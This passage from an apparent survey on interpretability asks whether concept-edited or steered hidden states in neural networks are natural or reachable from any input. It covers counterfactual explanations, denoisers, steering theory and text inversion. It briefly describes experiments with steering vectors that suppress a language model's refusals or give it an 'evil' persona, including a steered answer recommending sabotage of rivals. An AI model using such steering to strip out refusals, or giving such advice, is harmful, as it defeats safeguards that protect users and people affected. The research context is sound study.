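In one published example, the prompt asked for the solution to a cubic equation, while the steering pushed the model towards proper nouns and significant dates. Without projection, the model produced a long list of lettered pairs of numbers. With projection, it wrote a fairly readable but invented history of the equation. Projection improved both the fluency and the expression of the concept, but neither output solved the equation.

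The denoiser handles each position in the text separately, and its only information about the prompt is the noisy state. It therefore checks whether a state is typical of web text in general. Grant and colleagues' test is stricter because it requires the state to be typical of inputs with the requested concept value. A repaired state could pass as natural even if it would be very odd at that point in that sentence.

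The generative model is also imperfect on web text. Luo and colleagues compared generated and real states using the Fréchet distance, which is smaller when two sets have similar averages and covariances. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the distance was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real states and 6.91 for sparse autoencoder reconstructions. The difference between generated and real states was almost invisible in a plot of two principal components.

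### Whose distribution counts

For counterfactual explanations, there are two candidates for the reference distribution. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, distinguish what is true of the data from what the model has learned about the data. For a target class y⁺, they call a counterfactual x′ plausible or faithful according to the distribution it follows:

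$$\text{plausible: } x' \sim p(x \mid y^+) \qquad\qquad \text{faithful: } x' \sim p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$$

Here p is the real distribution of cases in the class, and p_θ is the one implied by a model with parameters θ.

The paper illustrates the difference with a classifier of handwritten digits and a 9 that should become a 7. The method of Wachter and colleagues returned an image almost identical to the 9, a second method returned something that resembled an adversarial example, and a third, which searches a generative model's latent space, produced a much more convincing 7. The classifier labeled all three as 7s with high confidence. The third image's realism came from the generative model, so it does not make the image the best explanation. The classifier may represent 7s in a much stranger way, which a realistic picture would conceal.

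To estimate p_θ, Altmeyer and colleagues treat the classifier's raw score for a class as a measure of how typical an input is. They start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust them to raise the score while adding noise, which yields a sample of inputs that are typical by this measure. Unfaithfulness is a counterfactual's average distance from this sample, and implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the class. Their method, ECCCo, adds to the usual search a reward for a high raw score and a penalty for uncertain predictions.

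On Californian housing data, the results depended on the classifier. With ordinary neural networks, ECCCo scored 3.69 for unfaithfulness and 1.94 for implausibility, while the latent-space method scored 3.96 and 0.58. With networks that had also learned to model the data, the scores were much closer, at 1.40 and 0.69 for ECCCo and 1.39 and 0.59 for the latent-space method. The conflict between faithfulness and plausibility therefore shrinks when the model has learned what realistic inputs look like.

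ECCCo has an advantage on this measure of faithfulness because it directly optimises the score used to generate the comparison sample. The differences on the handwritten digits were also tiny, with unfaithfulness between 0.243 and 0.248 for one classifier. The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility is more convincing than these numbers, since an explanation of a bad model should be allowed to look implausible.

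A method that learns the distribution of a model's hidden states can still bring in something foreign, even though the network itself produces those states and there is no separate, correct distribution for them to match. Luo and colleagues trained their denoiser on activations from a base Llama model, then used it to repair states in the instruction-tuned version, which has different weights. Projecting unedited states with the denoiser raised the loss by 0.086 in the instruction-tuned model, compared with 0.051 in the base model.

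The labels can also come from outside the model. Wurgaft and colleagues group their prompts by the correct answer, whatever the model answered. If the model answers "Thursday" when the correct answer is "Wednesday", its state still counts towards the Wednesday average. That average therefore describes how the network responds to questions whose answer is Wednesday. Grouping by the model's own answer would instead describe what the network treats as Wednesday, and would produce a different curve if the model made any mistakes.

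A natural hidden state can still be wrong. When a network misses a fracture on an X-ray, the hidden state that encodes "no fracture" is natural. Abid and colleagues trained one of their networks on images that showed dogs only in snow. A typical dog state in such a network may also encode snow, in which case an edit that turned a cat into a typical dog would also add snow. This would help a researcher find the fault, because the edit reproduces the association the network has learned.

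To correct a fracture the network missed, a doctor could use the network's hidden states from X-rays on which it did detect a fracture as examples of what the corrected state should look like. But if the network misses fractures on every image of a certain kind, none of its natural states combine a detected fracture with the other features of those images. The right correction would then have to leave the region that natural states occupy.

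## Whether any input could produce the edited state

Actionability requires that the person concerned be able to bring about the change. People can change a hidden state only indirectly, by changing the input from which the network computes it. If the requirement has a counterpart in hidden layers, it must concern something other than a person's control over the changed numbers.

### From a favourable point to an action

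Even for a loan application, a counterfactual that changes only features the applicant controls may be poor advice. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that it gives people a target without telling them how to reach it. In their example, a bank approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times their bank balance comes to $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30 per cent of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance:

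$$10{,}000 + 5 \times 3{,}000 = 25{,}000$$

This closes the gap, so the raise in the first counterfactual is two and a half times as large as necessary. Ignoring such links can also make the advice fail. For example, if the advice is to grow rice at a higher altitude, the predicted yield might not improve, because the temperature is lower there.

Karimi and colleagues treat an action as an intervention that sets some features to new values and recomputes everything that depends on them. They prove that changing the features named in a counterfactual generally produces that counterfactual only if no other feature depends on them.

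A concept edit is already an intervention in this sense, because the later layers recompute everything that follows from it. It therefore avoids the mistake in the loan example. The problem is that the edit overrides the earlier layers, and there may be no input from which they would have computed the new state.

One substitute for actionability is reachability, which requires that some actual input produces the edited state. Another is to require that the user can confirm that the new concept value is correct, as a doctor can after seeing a fracture on an X-ray.

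Users can vouch for corrections, but only for what they know. *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations* (Asemota and Hooker, 2024) makes this point about methods that ask users which features may change. Users may face too many features to judge, or know too little about the task. A doctor can vouch for a fracture but not for the hundreds of activations that an edit changes to encode it. A researcher who changes "boy" from singular to plural to study BERT can't vouch for the new value at all, because it is false of the sentence.

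A state can satisfy one substitute and fail the other. The doctor is right that the patient's X-ray shows a fracture, but the network computed the unedited state from that X-ray. A correct concept value doesn't establish that any X-ray would produce the edited state.

### Why steered states match no prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, study reachability for the steering of language models. A function is surjective if it reaches every point in its target space. Here the inputs are prompts of at most K tokens (words or pieces of words), and the targets are hidden states. Steering adds a vector v with strength λ at every position:

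$$\tilde{r}_i = F(\tilde{r}_{<i}, s_i; \Theta) + \lambda v$$

The function F uses the model's weights Θ to compute the state at position i from the token sᵢ and the states at earlier positions, which steering has also changed. The question is whether any prompt produces the edited state r̃ᵢ without steering.

The proof builds on Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, who show that different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last token. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random weights from which training starts. For two prompts s and s′, they consider

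$$h(\Theta) = \lVert r(s; \Theta) - r(s'; \Theta) \rVert_2^2$$

For standard language models this function is real-analytic, meaning a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. One choice of weights that separates the two prompts shows that the function is not zero everywhere, so random weights have zero probability of giving both prompts the same hidden state. Training preserves this property because a step of gradient descent cannot map a set of weights with positive volume to one with zero volume.

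Mishra and colleagues replace h with the squared distance between a steered state and another prompt's natural state:

$$g(\Theta, v) = \lVert r'_k - \tilde{r}_i \rVert_2^2$$

When v is zero, g equals h. Since h is not zero everywhere, neither is g. A random steering vector therefore has probability zero of producing a match. Because the number of prompts is finite, the probability of a match is still zero across all of them.

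In practice, a steering vector is usually the difference between the average states for two sets of prompts, so it depends on the weights and is not random. For these vectors, Mishra and colleagues construct particular weights that keep the steered and natural states apart. They assume that the prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Prompts for chat models often violate the second assumption, because they begin and end with the same formatting tokens. The result probably still holds, because subtracting the averages cancels any contribution that both sets share.

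Someone could also set v to the difference between two particular states, so that adding v to one state makes it match the other at one position. Mishra and colleagues prove that if v is also added at the next position, the states there almost surely differ.

### Searching for a matching prompt

Injectivity also makes it possible to search for the prompt that produced a state. The SipIt algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues relies on each state depending only on the current token and those before it. It tries tokens at the first position until one produces the observed state, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position.

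Mishra and colleagues ran this search on three chat models with 0.5 billion to about 1 billion parameters. They used ten prompts for each of two steering vectors, one that suppresses refusals and one that gives the model an "evil" persona. The search recovered the original prompts from the natural states but failed at the first token every time with steered states.

Taking the nearest token at each position, instead of requiring a match, mostly gave back the original prompt. For example, when asked how to get ahead in a career quickly, the steered model recommended sabotaging rivals. The reconstructed prompt was the same question, and the unsteered model answered it with ordinary advice about goals and skills.

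In another test, a model followed an instruction to copy a steered answer word for word, but its hidden states still differed from the steered ones. Placing examples of steered behaviour before the prompt did not bring the states closer either. In one Llama model, the distance from the steered states grew with the number of examples, even when the answers began to show the steered behaviour.

These searches cover only a tiny share of possible prompts. SipIt considers only prompts of the original length, and at the first position it can find at most one state per token in the vocabulary. The evidence that no prompt produces exactly the edited state comes from the theorem.

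### The need for a tolerance

Exact reachability is too strict a test of plausibility, because exact matches would be rare even if steering were harmless. The prompts produce a finite set of points in a continuous space, so almost any shift misses all of them. The theorem for random vectors sets no minimum length, so a random shift of length one billionth fails as surely as one that makes the model write nonsense. A state passed through a denoiser to bring it closer to the activation manifold would almost certainly fail too. By contrast, a whole state copied from an unrelated prompt passes at that position, however badly it fits the text.

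The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round their numbers. A state made of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers can take at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once prompts reach about 1,930 tokens, so some long prompts must share a state. The guarantee of a unique prompt therefore cannot hold literally on a computer, though this does not make steered states reachable. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover coarse rounding, although a model with four-bit weights gave similar experimental results.

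In practice, even natural states need a tolerance. Processing several inputs at once introduces small numerical differences, so Mishra and colleagues accepted a token if its state was about ten times closer than the next best. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that their search still recovers the prompt if the error e at each position satisfies

$$\lVert e \rVert_2 < \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

where Δ is the smallest distance between the states that two different next tokens would produce. Such distances vary greatly between layers. Among 100,000 prompts, the two closest last-token states in Llama 3.1 8B were 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. A tolerance of 0.1 would be a hundred times the smallest gap in the first layer but only a sixth of it in the last.

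A useful tolerance needs a suitable scale, but it also has to account for how later layers respond. In the career example, a Euclidean tolerance wide enough to accept the steered states would match them to the original question, which led to ordinary advice. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work how close steered states are to natural ones.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, give a partial answer by comparing effects instead of states. An attention head, the part of a language model that gathers information from other positions, takes a weighted average of their values. Suppose that a token t has weight aₜ and value vₜ, and that adding a prompt token p would contribute weight aₚ and value vₚ. An edit to t has the same effect as adding p if it gives t the weight and value

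$$a^* = a_t + a_p, \qquad v^* = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable edit exists if some direction in the hidden state changes the attention weight without changing the value. The match is exact for one position reading from t and for a family of related reading states. For other reading states, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from that family. Measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model followed this pattern, and errors tended to grow with the number of prompt or steered tokens.

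An unreachable state can therefore affect a head exactly as a real prompt would. But the proof covers a single layer and holds the other states fixed, so it does not show that the whole model would behave the same way. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) expresses a prompt's effect as a shift in the activations. This shift is reachable because a real prompt produces it, but it depends on the prompt and the response tokens, so a fixed steering vector can only approximate it.

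### Images can change by small amounts

Reachability can be too lenient for images, because pixel values can change almost continuously. Let J be the matrix that records how each activation changes with each pixel. If J has full rank, every sufficiently small edit δ is reachable through a small change to the image, approximately

$$\delta_x = J^\top (J J^\top)^{-1} \delta$$

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while the layer of ResNet18 discussed earlier has 512 activations, so there can be many ways to change the pixels to produce the edited activations. Each stored value has only 256 possible levels, which may prevent an exact match but not a close one.

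An image that produces the edited state may differ from the original only by invisible noise, like an adversarial example, so a test of whether an input could produce that state should require a realistic image. Some edits fail even when any image is allowed. For example, no image can produce a negative activation in a layer that ends in a ReLU.

Language models can also receive continuous inputs called soft tokens, which need not correspond to any word. Mishra and colleagues exclude these from their theorem, but their attempts to reproduce steered answers with up to 15 soft tokens failed. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) draws a similar distinction for recovering inputs. A search over arbitrary inputs may return one that looks nothing like the original, whereas restricting the search to language makes recovery possible.

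### Turning an edited state back into text

A more practical test is to look for a text whose representation is close to the edited state and read it. *CausaLM* (2020) assumed that comparing a text's original and edited representations approximates comparing the text with a properly edited version. Turning the edited representation into words lets a person check this assumption.

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, did so for short biographies. An encoder turns each biography s into a single vector, an edit f changes its gender information, and an inverter writes a new biography:

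$$s' = \mathrm{enc}^{-1}\big(f(\mathrm{enc}(s))\big)$$

The inverter consists of two language models. One makes a first guess from the edited vector, and the other repeatedly revises that guess after comparing the guess's vector with the edited one.

The new text also provides a tolerance. If z′ is the edited vector, then

$$\min_t \lVert \mathrm{enc}(t) - z' \rVert_2 \le \lVert \mathrm{enc}(s') - z' \rVert_2$$

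so encoding the new biography gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest reachable vector. A small distance shows that the edited vector is nearly reachable. A large one is inconclusive, because a better inverter might find a closer text.

The MiMiC edit matches the mean and covariance of one gender's vectors to those of the other. Readers identified the subject as male in 82 per cent of biographies edited from female to male, up from 3 per cent of the originals. In the other direction, the share identified as female rose from 10 to 86 per cent. The LEACE edit removes gender information without setting a new value, yet the share of originally female biographies that readers took to be about men rose from 11 to 66 per cent. English biographies without any sign of gender are rare, so the inverter may have had to produce gendered text. Similarly, a subject without grammatical number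 has no true label.

The edited biographies were about as predictable to a language model as unedited biographies that had been through the inverter. This is weak evidence of reachability, since a language model can write fluent text from a vector that no text produces. However, readers found the originals significantly more readable than the versions that MiMiC changed from female to male.

The texts also show other, stereotyped changes that someone looking only at the vectors could easily miss. In one example, a male lawyer became "Ms. Wax", and the new biography added family law to the practice areas. Doctors often lost the title "Dr." and became "Ms." when the edit made them female, while "developer" became more common in edits from female to male.

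However, the inverter itself also changes details such as numbers, places and wording. A profession classifier was 86.4 per cent accurate on the original biographies and 81.5 per cent accurate on unedited biographies that had been through the inverter. Avitan and colleagues therefore compare word frequencies in edited biographies with those in unedited reconstructions. This separates the average effect of the edit from that of the inverter, but it cannot establish which of them added family law to a particular lawyer's biography.

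### Natural for some input, but not for this run

Even a reachable state may be out of place. Asemota and Hooker make the corresponding criticism of density as a plausibility test for counterfactual explanations, since it shows only that someone could have the suggested features, not that this person could. They instead compare the proposed change, e − x, with the most similar changes Dᵢ that occurred in records of people over time:

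$$L = \min_{|I| = s} \frac{1}{s} \sum_{i \in I} \lVert (e - x) - D_i \rVert$$

Here I is a set of s recorded changes. One test compared this measure with a standard sparsity measure, each used alongside proximity, to generate counterfactuals for people with a predicted income below $50,000. With the standard measure, 93 per cent reached the wanted prediction, but 84 per cent changed something that the simulation treated as fixed, such as race or nationality. With the new measure, none changed anything fixed, but only 53 per cent reached the wanted prediction.

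One could compare an edit to a hidden state with the difference between the states produced by paired inputs, such as "the boy" and "the boys". But a language model computes a state for every position at every layer, so editing one state leaves others that still reflect the original input. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) describes the same problem in text, where changing the gender of one word but not the others can make a sentence ungrammatical.

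Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Emergent World Representations*, which studies a small model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They used a probe to change a single disc from white to black in the model's representation of the board. They argue that editing one layer is unlikely to work, because later layers also take input from earlier positions, which still represent the old board. Later computation corrects part of the edit, so they repeat it at every subsequent layer.

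Researchers have seen similar conflicts after editing a model's weights to change a fact. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes later layers moving back towards the original answer. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that some later components keep processing the original fact. These edits change the weights instead of a single state, so they provide only indirect evidence about concept edits.

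Large models sometimes recover from steering in the middle of an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards topics unrelated to the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B explicitly started again and gave a better response in 3.8 per cent of its answers, although the steering continued. Smaller models did so less than 1 per cent of the time, and no model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering.

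The conflict with the unedited prompt may contribute to this recovery, but the text already in the answer also matters. Even an unsteered model corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases when its answer began with off-topic text. After a correction, the text already back on topic explained only about half of the improvement. The states of the original prompt could explain some of the rest, but the experiments did not isolate their effect.

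An edit can still work when the edited state is inconsistent with the states around it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) restored one position's state in a Mamba model, a language model that does not use attention, and recovered almost all of the original output, although every other position still reflected a corrupted input. Only one block remained after the edited layer, so the other states had little opportunity to interfere. Zhu and Zhu found that steering a single token at the end of the prompt often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer, and harmed the model's other abilities less. Their experiments do not show whether the changed state or the first words it produces carry the effect forward.

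Copying every position's state at one layer from another prompt of the same length removes the conflict for the layers above, which then compute exactly what they would have computed for that prompt. For "the boys with the keys", this replaces the state at "boys" as well as the state just before the verb. But it also copies every other difference between the two runs, and running the second prompt unedited would give the same output.
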